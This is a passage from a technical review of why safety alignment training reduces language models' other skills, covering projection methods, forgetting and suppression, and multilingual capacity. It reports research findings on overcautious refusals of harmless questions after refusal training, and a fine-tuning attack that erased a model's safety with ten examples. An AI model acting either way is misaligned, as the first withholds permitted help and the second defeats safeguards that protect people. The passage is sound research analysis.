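### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

The simplest version of the theory treats safety as a single direction, and Young cites evidence that refusal is approximately a single direction. Broad alignment training covers much more than refusal, so it matters whether safety as a whole occupies a small region that training can target separately.

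*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests whether safety can be isolated in a model's weights. It subtracts the weights before alignment from the weights afterwards and takes the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. It then measures how much of a later task update falls inside that subspace, and compares updates that keep only this part with updates that remove it. It concludes that safety subspaces are not linearly distinct, which makes it less likely that safety can be protected by isolating it from task updates. The tests concern safety lost to later task training rather than task performance lost to alignment training, but entangled directions would cause interference in both cases.

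Other work finds structure that looks more favourable. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten components account for 60–70% of the variation in activations on misaligned answers. Ordinary answers might rely on the same components, though, and the remaining 30–40% of the variation lies outside them. *AlignMerge* (2025) bases a model-merging method on an "alignment subspace" but treats this subspace as a low-rank proxy that may leave out some of what matters for safety.

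These results are stronger evidence against a single safety direction than against a measurable overlap. Young's equations allow any value of τ, including a high one, and have a version for several safety directions. A method that protects capabilities needs only some update that improves safety without affecting the protected tasks. Such an update can exist even if the strongest directions of ordinary alignment training are thoroughly entangled with other capabilities.

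### Shared components

Two tasks can also overlap in the parts of a network they rely on. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in four models with 124 million to seven billion parameters, using two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

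To find which network connections a task depends on, one study masked the informative words in the task's inputs and estimated how much the score would change if a given connection carried the signal from the masked input instead of the original. It selected the 400 connections with the largest estimates. Replacing the signals on those connections reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections. The layers that fine-tuning changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections, so the size of a change poorly predicts the damage it does.

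Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on the datasets for the other two kinds of task, which gave 24 pairs per model. Performance on the other task generally fell, and they report that in all four models it fell further when the two tasks shared more of their important components. The paper's pair-by-pair figures for Llama-2-7B, the largest model, are hard to reconcile with this. If the changes are all losses, the rank correlation between loss and overlap is about −0.2. Training on one question-answering set lowered that model's score by 88% on a translation set with an overlap of 3.5%, but by only 2% on a sentiment set with an overlap of 47%.

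All eight of Llama-3.2-1B's losses above 30% followed training on sentiment, where the right answer is a single label. The model may have learned to answer everything with a label, in which case overlap would explain little of the loss.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention in which they froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations tested, on two of the smaller models (Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B), the model scored 2% to 84% higher on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing leaves less of the model free to learn the first task, so it should not have relieved a shortage of capacity. But they report no run that froze an equal number of random components, and freezing almost any components limits how much fine-tuning can change a model. The published results for this experiment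 also omit the first task's score, so performance on the second task may have held up partly because the model learned less of the first. None of the three tasks in the experiment involved values.

### Two projection methods for safety training

Two recent methods apply projection to safety training in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Neither method adds capacity to the model, whereas routing tasks to separate adapters does.

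Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the inputs that general tasks send to each weight matrix. Their method, NSPO, has four steps:

1. Run 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the original model. For each weight matrix W, collect the vectors that enter it as the columns of a matrix K.
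2. Find the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, which are the main directions among those inputs. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above 0.0005 and put the remaining ones, which the general examples hardly use, in a matrix Û.
3. During safety training, have the model write several answers to each prompt, score them with a separate safety classifier, and compute the gradient that favours the safer ones.
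4. Multiply that gradient by ÛÛᵀ before changing W.

Any change Δ built from such steps satisfies ΔK ≈ 0, so (W + Δ)K ≈ WK. The updated matrix gives nearly the same outputs as W on the general examples, but its outputs on other examples can change.

On two sets of harmful requests, NSPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 13.83% to 0.50% (HarmBench) and from 41.88% to 19.54% (SORRY-Bench). The model's accuracy went from 81.65% to 81.96% on school mathematics and from 71.71% to 71.74% on broad knowledge. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the HarmBench rate fell from 7.50% to 0.18%, but the rate at which a judge preferred the model's responses on ordinary instructions also fell, from 96.15% to 93.23%.

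The most informative comparison keeps NSPO's reinforcement learning algorithm but removes its projection. Without any restraint, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, it kept its ability but gained much less safety. NSPO did well on both. Niu and colleagues also report that NSPO moved the model's weights further than either of the other runs did, although their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the weights. If that is right, the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

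NSPO's small capability losses do not show that τ is small, though Young reads them as a sign that it is. In Young's own equations, a perfect projection leaves capabilities unchanged at any value of τ, and a large τ would instead reduce the safety gained from training.

The other method, OGPSA, comes from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* and works with gradients instead of inputs. Every few steps, training pauses to compute the gradient of the loss on about 200 examples of helpful answers and, separately, on about 200 of truthful answers. OGPSA turns these two gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U. From each safety gradient g it then subtracts the part that lies in their span:

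g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).

To first order, a small step along g̃ changes neither the helpfulness loss nor the truthfulness loss. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation on safety data. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Before | Plain safety training | General data mixed in | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 73.16 | 97.14 |
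| WildChat (safety) | 16.00 | 65.80 | 35.20 | 63.60 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 56.93 | 63.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.49 | 3.03 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.86 | 70.64 |

OGPSA restored nearly all the lost instruction-following and most of the lost factual recall, but broad knowledge ended slightly lower than with plain training. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it recovered 60% of the loss on IFEval, but the model was somewhat less safe than with plain training, scoring 45.80 on WildChat instead of 59.40.

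Protection was fairly specific to the chosen reference examples. In a run with preference optimisation alone, the SimpleQA score was 1.57 after plain training, 1.94 with only the helpfulness gradient projected out, and 3.17 with only the truthfulness gradient projected out. A team that wants to keep its router working would presumably need to include routing examples among the references.

The table is not a full answer to the papers of 2022. Mixing in general data is a form of weighted sum, but the baseline used only one mixture, with 10,000 general examples and 10,000 safety examples. Its safety scores suggest that this was too much general data, and a tuned mixture might have come closer to OGPSA. The paper leaves stronger baselines with matched computing power to future work.

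Both methods still provide evidence about the cause of the loss. If these models had lacked the capacity for both the new safety behaviour and the old skills, forbidding some updates could not have made them hold both. OGPSA forbids only two directions at a time in a space of about seven billion dimensions, one per weight, and IFEval ended 12 points higher. Most of that loss must therefore have come from the particular updates that plain training made. However, the safety data in both studies mainly concern harmful requests, so neither result rules out a lack of capacity when the values are much broader.

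These results also do not isolate gradient conflict from every other cause. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* presents gradient interference as one important source of the alignment tax, alongside others such as poor data and badly calibrated refusals. Projection may also prevent a model from learning a behavior, such as refusing too readily, that would have hidden a skill without erasing it.

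Capacity does become a limit again as the protected set grows. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined. They attribute this to a smaller null space, the set of directions that the examples leave unused. An activation has a fixed number of dimensions, and varied enough text will use all of them to some extent, so the method needs a threshold above zero for counting a direction as unused. A developer who tried to protect every narrow task while adding many values could run out of free directions well before the model ran out of storage. That capacity limit would come from the training method, and another method might avoid it.

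### Why curvature can defeat projection

A gradient describes the error only near the current weights. At (1, 0), the toy model performs the narrow task perfectly, and the task's gradient is zero. Every update therefore has an inner product of zero with that gradient, so a first-order test detects no conflict. Yet training on the values alone raises the narrow task's error to 0.72.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses this situation with the roles reversed, where later fine-tuning damages safety. It assumes that the original training has reached an optimum, so that the gradient vanishes. The loss from a change Δ in the weights is then approximately

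½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in each direction. If P picks out the sensitive directions and the curvature along each of them is at least λ, the loss is at least about ½λ‖PΔ‖². Movement in other directions cannot cancel it. For the narrow task in the toy model, the matrix of second derivatives plays the part of F. It has a 1 for x and zeros elsewhere, and a change of (−1.2, 0.6) gives ½ × 1.2² = 0.72, the error found above.

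*The Geometry of Forgetting* uses the same quadratic form to define an ellipsoid of safe updates, long in the directions that alignment barely depends on and short in the sensitive ones. It derives the alignment tax as the task performance a developer must give up to keep updates inside the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid were defined for a narrow task instead of alignment, it would show how much value training is possible without too much damage to the task. The damage grows with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in one direction do a hundred times the damage of one.

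Recomputing the narrow task's gradient at each step helps. Suppose training on the values starts at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 and projects out that gradient each time. On the first step there is nothing to remove, and x falls to 0.4. The narrow task now has a gradient along x, so projection holds x there and later steps change only y. The narrow task's error stops at 0.18 instead of 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.01, it stops at 0.0018. This is one way a smaller learning rate, which Lin and colleagues found to reduce losses from fine-tuning, could help without adding capacity.

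OGPSA's results fit this account. When the reference directions were never recomputed, the SimpleQA score was 1.50, no better than the 1.57 from plain preference optimisation. Recomputing them every ten steps gave 2.91, every five steps 3.35, and every two steps 3.49. However, IFEval fell from 63.40 to 59.89 when the interval was shortened from five steps to two. The theory guarantees only that the reference losses are preserved to first order, and test scores can change even if those losses stay the same.

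Curvature affects NSPO less because NSPO constrains what a matrix does to its inputs. If ΔK is exactly zero in every matrix, the model's output on those examples stays the same however much the weights change. In practice ΔK is small but not zero, and the discrepancy can grow large over a long enough training run. Routing queries that use directions absent from the 1,000 examples would have no protection.

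## Skills that are lost and skills that are only suppressed

A model that scores lower on a task after alignment training may have lost the skill, kept it but stopped using it, or started giving correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejects. A shortage of capacity can explain only the loss of a skill, because the model evidently has room for any skill it has kept.

### Rescoring, prompting and retraining

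Rescoring is the simplest test of whether a skill is lost or only suppressed. If a task asks for "Item 7" and the model writes "7" after alignment training, a rule that accepts both will recover the score from the same answers. Evaluators have to set the rule before the final results come in and apply it to the original model too, since a loose enough rule would hide real errors.

Rescoring cannot detect a suppressed skill, because the answers really are wrong. Worked examples in the prompt might detect it. They don't change the weights, so a skill that returns was probably already there. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored capabilities that a model seemed to have lost. But models also learn from prompts. Five labels with an example of each might teach routing to a model that had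 never done it, so the same prompt should also be tested on a copy of the model from before it learned the task.

Developers can test whether a skill was overwritten or only suppressed by retraining the model on it. An overwritten skill should take about as many examples to relearn as it took to learn the first time, and a suppressed skill should take far fewer. Measuring the model's values again after retraining can also reveal a shortage of capacity, because a model with no spare capacity could recover the skill only by displacing something else, perhaps those values.

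Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a strict version of the retraining test. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained copies of the model from various points for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested each copy on the other half. A copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and one from the end of training scored 96%. The retraining questions didn't contain the tested facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Without retraining, the final model scored about 20%, so most of the apparent forgetting was suppression, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

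They report a similar effect for safety. Ten training examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a new, obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence, because refusing may be easy to learn from scratch. Xie and colleagues found that ten safety examples raised a reasoning model's average safety score from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on the dataset. They think the examples activate knowledge the model already has. Ruling out fast new learning would require giving the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse.

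Suppression and gradient conflict can both occur in the same drop in performance. Zheng and colleagues found that the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions during those first 150 steps. This conflict explains why training changed the weights as it did, and the retraining test shows how that change affected the old facts. Freezing the model's bottom layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, although it left fewer weights free to store facts about the new people.

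### How facts can disappear and come back

Palit and colleagues worked out how this can happen. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate halves of the possible answers. For example, the two groups shared no hometowns. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

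Their explanation starts from a simplified memory in which each fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for its subject:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ.

The part μ is common to all keys, eᵢ belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. The model turns a key into an internal state h and reads the answer from that. A training step on a new fact b moves the state of an old fact a in proportion to the inner product of their keys. The individual parts are almost at right angles to one another, so this product is close to α for every pair. All the old states therefore move together:

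dh/dt = −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error gradient over the new facts.

Every new answer lies in B's half, so this common shift pushes all facts towards that half, and B's answers outrank A's. But the states of A's facts hardly move relative to one another, so the information that distinguishes them survives.

The recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales each state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, normalisation then shrinks the part of the state that identifies the individual fact. This helps with the new facts at first, because the parts that identify them point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, and training removes it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting damage.

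Palit and colleagues tested the explanation on the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B. They picked real-world facts that it knew, fine-tuned it on new ones, and removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Removing the strongest direction also reduced recall of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on the new facts, the edited model still recalled more of the old ones.

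The old facts returned without the edit when the new facts paired invented people with random answers, but stayed hidden when the new facts were about real products and their makers. This is presumably because the kind of product hints at the kind of maker, so the common shift remained useful. Value data may resemble the product data in this respect, since many of the preferred replies share a tone or style. This extrapolates from facts to values, and from a single pretrained model.

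### One training run, three outcomes

Yuan's study of company filings, which opened this report, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Yuan wrote down the analysis in advance and ran the training with eight random seeds. Two of the seeds repeated pilot runs, and the other six were new. The objective combined the preference loss with a term that rewards the better answer directly:

L = −log σ(m) − 0.5 ℓ(better),

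where m is the margin between the two answers and ℓ(better) is the log-probability per token of the better one. Training ran for 180 steps of eight pairs each.

Yuan tested whether routing, extraction and tool calling had each survived, using 160 test items per skill. A tool call needed the right arguments as well as the right tool. A skill counted as preserved only if its change was within 5 points of zero in at least seven of the eight runs, and if both 90% confidence intervals for the change, one across seeds and one across test items, also lay within that range. This standard is more demanding than failing to find a difference.

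| Task | Before | After (mean of 8 runs) | Change | Interval across seeds | Interval across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Extraction passed. Tool calls narrowly failed on the interval across items, mostly because the model put the wrong ticker in otherwise correct calls. Routing failed in every run.

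In the pilot, extraction accuracy appeared to collapse partway through training because the model began to write "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1", and the scorer required an exact match. After the pilot and before the full study, Yuan adopted a lenient rule that treats the two forms as the same. At the same point in training in the full study, average accuracy was 0.616 under the strict scorer and 0.988 under the lenient one. With the strict scorer alone, the study would have wrongly reported that the model had lost the skill.

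Format errors explain at most about a third of the accuracy lost on routing. At the end of training, 10.6% of the replies were outside the five permitted labels. Even if lenient scoring counted all of them as correct, accuracy would be 74.2%, still almost 20 points below where it started. Many of these replies weren't correct answers in the wrong format anyway. The model invented labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which are capitalized like the real labels but don't correspond to any category.

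The same training run thus left extraction intact and ruined classification, which a pure capacity explanation would not have predicted. If tasks lost performance in proportion to the information in their answers, filling in three fields should have suffered more than choosing among five labels. The final scores are consistent with an adapter that had too little capacity if the tool calls in the preference data helped maintain the extraction skill, but, as the first section noted, they are also consistent with ordinary overwriting.

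The changes in routing scores during training are harder to explain by a shortage of capacity. Routing had already fallen 8.6 points by step 20, after at most 160 pairs. It reached an average low of 58.7% when the margin was about 3, then rose to 63.6% as training continued on the same pairs. If the adapter had been running out of capacity, routing shouldn't have partly recovered. The eight runs also had the same capacity and data, yet their final routing scores ranged from 48.75% to 76.88%.

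The partial recovery came entirely from format. Replies outside the five labels rose from 0.1% at step 20 to 19.6% at the low point, then fell to 10.6%. Replies with a permitted but wrong label rose throughout, from 14.8% to 25.8%. This looks like the pattern Palit and colleagues found for facts, where a temporary collapse overlaps with a slow decline, but nobody has checked whether the mechanism is the same.

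Yuan also measured how probable the correct answers remained. Their log-probability per token fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing, so a typical correct token kept about 86%, 35% and 23% of its former probability. Tool calls lost few points despite the large drop because the model always picks the most probable token, which was usually still the correct one. In routing, some correct labels may have been only slightly less probable than a wrong one. Comparing the probabilities of the five labels directly would show how often that happened, but in Yuan's tests the model answered freely.

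Yuan ran neither the prompting test nor the retraining test, so the remaining loss in routing could be suppression or overwriting. Yuan also did no run without the term that rewards the better answer, so it is unclear which part of the objective caused the damage. At least half of the extraction items concerned the same company and section as a filing used for one of the preference pairs, and that familiarity may have protected the skill. The study covers one model, three tasks and artificial preferences that were easy to tell apart, and none of the tasks involved safety.

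### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Another model wrote Yuan's preference pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers and seems to forget less as a result. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on unrelated skills. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their old skills than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

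They looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting and settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y)/π(y)].

The sum runs over possible answers y. It is large when the trained model gives little probability to answers the original model would often give.

Two models can be equally good at a task but differ greatly in how far they diverge from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task in which a network classifies a handwritten digit, and any even answer counts as correct if the digit is even. Suppose the original network, shown an even digit, gives 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to odd digits. One way to reach 99% accuracy is to scale up the even answers in proportion, to about 74% and 25%. Another is to put 98% on "8" and 1% on "4". The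 divergence from the original is 0.43 in the first case and 2.74 in the second. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves towards whichever solution its labels specify.

In the toy task, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models, it explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned the toy network on the labels that reach perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

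*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of only 0.52 between the divergence and the drop on other tasks across several models, methods and datasets. A larger divergence did not always bring more forgetting. The paper does confirm that supervised training on answers produced by reinforcement learning reduces forgetting.

These comparisons are evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, because the same network learned the new task and kept more of its old skills when it trained on different correct answers. Capacity could still contribute, since unfamiliar answers may take more of it to store.

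### The safety tax on reasoning models

Supervised safety training can be an extreme case of training on foreign answers. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied three 32-billion-parameter models trained to reason at length before answering. This reasoning training had made the models less safe. Their shared base model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions, while s1.1-32B, one of the three, did so for 60.4%.

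Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal examples give a short, fixed line of thought and then refuse immediately. SafeChain examples contain long chains of reasoning that another model produced. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the share of harmful answers, both in percent.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
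|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.40 | 0.80 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.70 | 6.30 | 42.10 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.50 | 1.20 | 30.50 |

s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.40% to 32.49% with DirectRefusal and to 56.31% with SafeChain. The DirectRefusal score is below the 40.76% that the base model averaged before any reasoning training.

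LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer, which doesn't fit the trade-off between safety and reasoning that these averages suggest. The drop is about 16 of the test's 198 questions, so some of it could be chance. But if the loss is real, newly acquired safety can't have displaced the model's reasoning.

A shortage of storage is also unlikely to explain the drop in reasoning. By the same rough count as for Yuan's adapter, memorising all 1,000 safety examples would take about 500,000 bits, less than 0.001% of what a 32-billion-parameter model can hold. The model may well have been full already, but displacing so little information should not halve its reasoning score.

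DeepSeek32B lost only one point after training on SafeChain, whose examples came from a larger model of the same family. Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data reduces performance less when it resembles what the model would write anyway. But SafeChain also improved safety less in DeepSeek32B, where harmful answers fell by under 9 points, compared with nearly 30 in s1.1-32B.

### Safety data in the model's own words

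To test the conjecture directly, Xie and colleagues asked the model to rewrite each line of reasoning and each refusal in its own words. They kept the original wherever the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, and then fine-tuned as usual.

The benefit of rewording varied considerably between datasets. It avoided 77% of the loss in reasoning accuracy on DirectRefusal (the refusals in the first section's example), 58% on R1-ACT, and only 20% on STAR-1. DirectRefusal's reasoning is short and always the same, and a rewritten version is probably longer and more varied, so some of the gain may come from length or variety rather than familiarity. In a 32-billion-parameter model, training on the original DirectRefusal data reduced average accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, while training on the reworded data reduced it to 60.1%. The reworded data also gave a slightly lower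 safety score (93.9% against 97.0%).

As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems grew less like those of the starting model, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, they kept the total at 600 examples and increased the reworded share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include the same condition, 600 examples with none reworded, but accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second, so the exact figures are uncertain even if the trends are clear.

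Some of the reasoning ability that seems lost may only be suppressed. Before safety training, the model answered every question in a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. After training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, it answered only about half of them and often used stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". Xie and colleagues also compared its answers to mathematics problems with the original model's, and they attribute the low word overlap to these phrases. If they are right, the model was refusing some of the problems, which is little evidence of whether it could still solve them. Counting how many of the wrong answers were refusals would measure how much this contributed to the apparent loss.

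The evaluation may also have distorted the results by allowing 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together, which is tight for a model that reasons at length. Before any safety training, the reasoning model scored 28.7% on a broad knowledge test, half the 57.4% scored by the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. Some of its answers may have been cut off, and safety data that changes the length of the reasoning would change how often that happens.

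The result least favourable to a capacity explanation comes from a rank-16 adapter that Xie and colleagues trained on the reworded DirectRefusal data. Average safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, while reasoning accuracy went from 57.8% to 59.2%. An adapter has far less room for new behaviour than the full set of weights, yet this one learned the refusals with no measurable loss of reasoning accuracy. The learning rate was a fifth of that used in the full fine-tuning, which probably helped. Training the same adapter on the original wording barely changed safety or reasoning, so there is no matching case in which foreign wording made an adapter safe and damaged its reasoning.

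Given this and the work on reinforcement learning, the distance between the training answers and the model's own predicts the loss better than the amount of safety the model learns. But we can't tell from distance alone whether a model trained on answers unlike its own overwrites its old skills or only stops using them. Zheng and colleagues' test would help here too. If the model trained on the original refusals recovered after retraining on a few ordinary mathematics solutions, including on problems unlike those it had just seen, then most of its reasoning had survived the safety training.

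## Whether more capacity removes the loss

If alignment training takes up capacity that other skills need, a larger model should lose less from the same training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared seven models at the AI company Anthropic, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies to ordinary requests. In separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful reply. As with InstructGPT, the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, here called a preference model, for reinforcement learning.

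After alignment training, the small models did worse on a wide range of standard tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on questions without worked examples, and about as well as before on questions with them. Models already fine-tuned on Python showed the same pattern in programming, although the alignment data contained hardly any code.

Extra capacity can prevent a loss, but it can't explain the large models' gain. That gain disappeared when the prompt contained worked examples, so the training had probably taught the models to handle a question given on its own, much as examples would. The small models' losses could also have explanations other than limited capacity. Askell and colleagues had already found that changing only the prompt made small models perform worse while large ones held steady.

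Training was also harder for the small models. Nearly all the comparisons used replies written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference models had to judge replies from small models that were unlike those they had learned from. Training was less stable at small sizes, and Bai and colleagues cut some runs short. Their format for multiple-choice questions tended to help large models and hurt small ones. They also cite evidence that larger models forget less, and expect this to explain part of the result. Even at a single size, the loss depends on how far training goes. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that the loss grew as the reward rose, so a fair comparison between sizes would match the models on the reward they gained.

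A simpler experiment with the preference models avoids some of these problems. Bai and colleagues trained them on both kinds of comparison with the loss

L = L(helpful) + λ L(harmless).

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the largest. The two kinds of data conflict strongly, since a model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other. To do well on both, a model has to recognise which kind of request it has been given. Bai and colleagues suggest that large models do this better, and a separate test supports this. Given ten harmful prompts as examples, a detector that used the models' activations scored 0.86 on the smallest model and 0.94 on the largest, where guessing gives 0.5. Size may therefore help by letting the model tell situations apart, which would mean that small models are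 limited more by their features than by their storage.

The same paper includes a narrow task, judging which of two summaries is better. Large preference models trained on both the summaries and the helpful and harmless data did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

Xie and colleagues more recently ran their refusal experiments on models of two sizes. Training on the original refusals reduced reasoning accuracy about half as much in the 32-billion-parameter model as in the seven-billion-parameter one, but the loss that remained after rewording the refusals was nearly the same at both sizes (8 or 9 points). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may have differed in more than size.

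### Many languages in one model

Multilingual training offers much better measurements of what happens when many tasks share a model. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially for languages with little text of their own. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and the 100-language model scored 67.7%, compared with 71.8% for the 7-language model. They called this the curse of multilinguality and attributed it to each language having less capacity.

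They then widened the network as they added languages, from 768 numbers per activation to 960 for 30 languages and 1,152 for 100. The 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one, but the 100-language model did not. They blamed its shared vocabulary, which had stayed at 150,000 tokens. In another test, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total parameter count constant. Accuracy still rose by 2.8 points. One part of a model can evidently be short of capacity while another has some to spare, so total size is only a rough guide to whether a model has enough.

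Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, separated the number of languages from the amount of data. For each language pair they compared the test loss of a model trained on that pair alone with the loss of a model trained on several:

I = [L(alone) − L(shared)] / L(alone).

A negative I means interference, and a positive one means the other languages helped. When 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the data, interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At about 700 million, the other languages helped considerably. For translation into English, only the smallest model showed interference.

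This is good evidence for a capacity limit, because the size at which interference disappeared depended on the amount of data. A 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish pairs went from gain to loss at the same proportion of other data as a 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million pairs. Both had about 11.6 parameters per Spanish pair. A general advantage of large models, such as more stable training, wouldn't obviously produce that match.

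The number of languages mattered much less. When Shaham and colleagues held the other data at 15.2 million pairs and spread it over one, four or fourteen languages, the result hardly changed, and more languages helped slightly when Spanish data was scarce. If values behave the same way, the amount of value data would do more harm than the number of values it covers.

Sampling also affects interference. Developers often show small datasets more often than their size warrants, using a temperature T:

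share of a dataset ∝ (its share of all the data)^(1/T).

Suppose one language pair has 15 million examples and another has 150,000. At a sampling temperature of 1, the larger pair supplies 99% of the training examples. At 5, a common setting, it supplies about 72%. Shaham and colleagues found that their two larger models did clearly worse at temperatures of 3 and above, and that 1 or 2 was often better for both large and small datasets. They suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference resulted from a badly chosen temperature.

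### Scaling laws for languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, drew on 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to eight billion parameters, to estimate how much extra size each language requires. Their law for the loss on one language is

L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the training tokens for that language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of size or data removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. A positive φ means that more languages demand a larger model, and a negative ψ means that they reduce the data each one needs. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04.

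By this law, a developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without any loss needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data, which is 32% less data per language. If every language needed its own parameters, four times the languages would need four times the parameters. Languages evidently share most of the capacity they need, which is what redundancy represents in the capacity-redundancy inequality. The law's first term also has no threshold below which an extra language uses no capacity. That fits gradual crowding among features better than a capacity limit that is reached suddenly.

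Under this law, going from 7 to 100 languages should take about 1.9 times the parameters. Widening the 100-language model gave it about 2.25 times as many, not counting the vocabulary, but did not remove the loss. The two studies used different data and models, so this is only a rough check, but it is consistent with Conneau and colleagues' view that the vocabulary was the problem.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, asked how many dimensions a model needs to represent the same meanings in many languages. Their construction joins a vector z for the meaning to a vector u, of length r, for the language:

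x = (z, u) / √(1 + r²).

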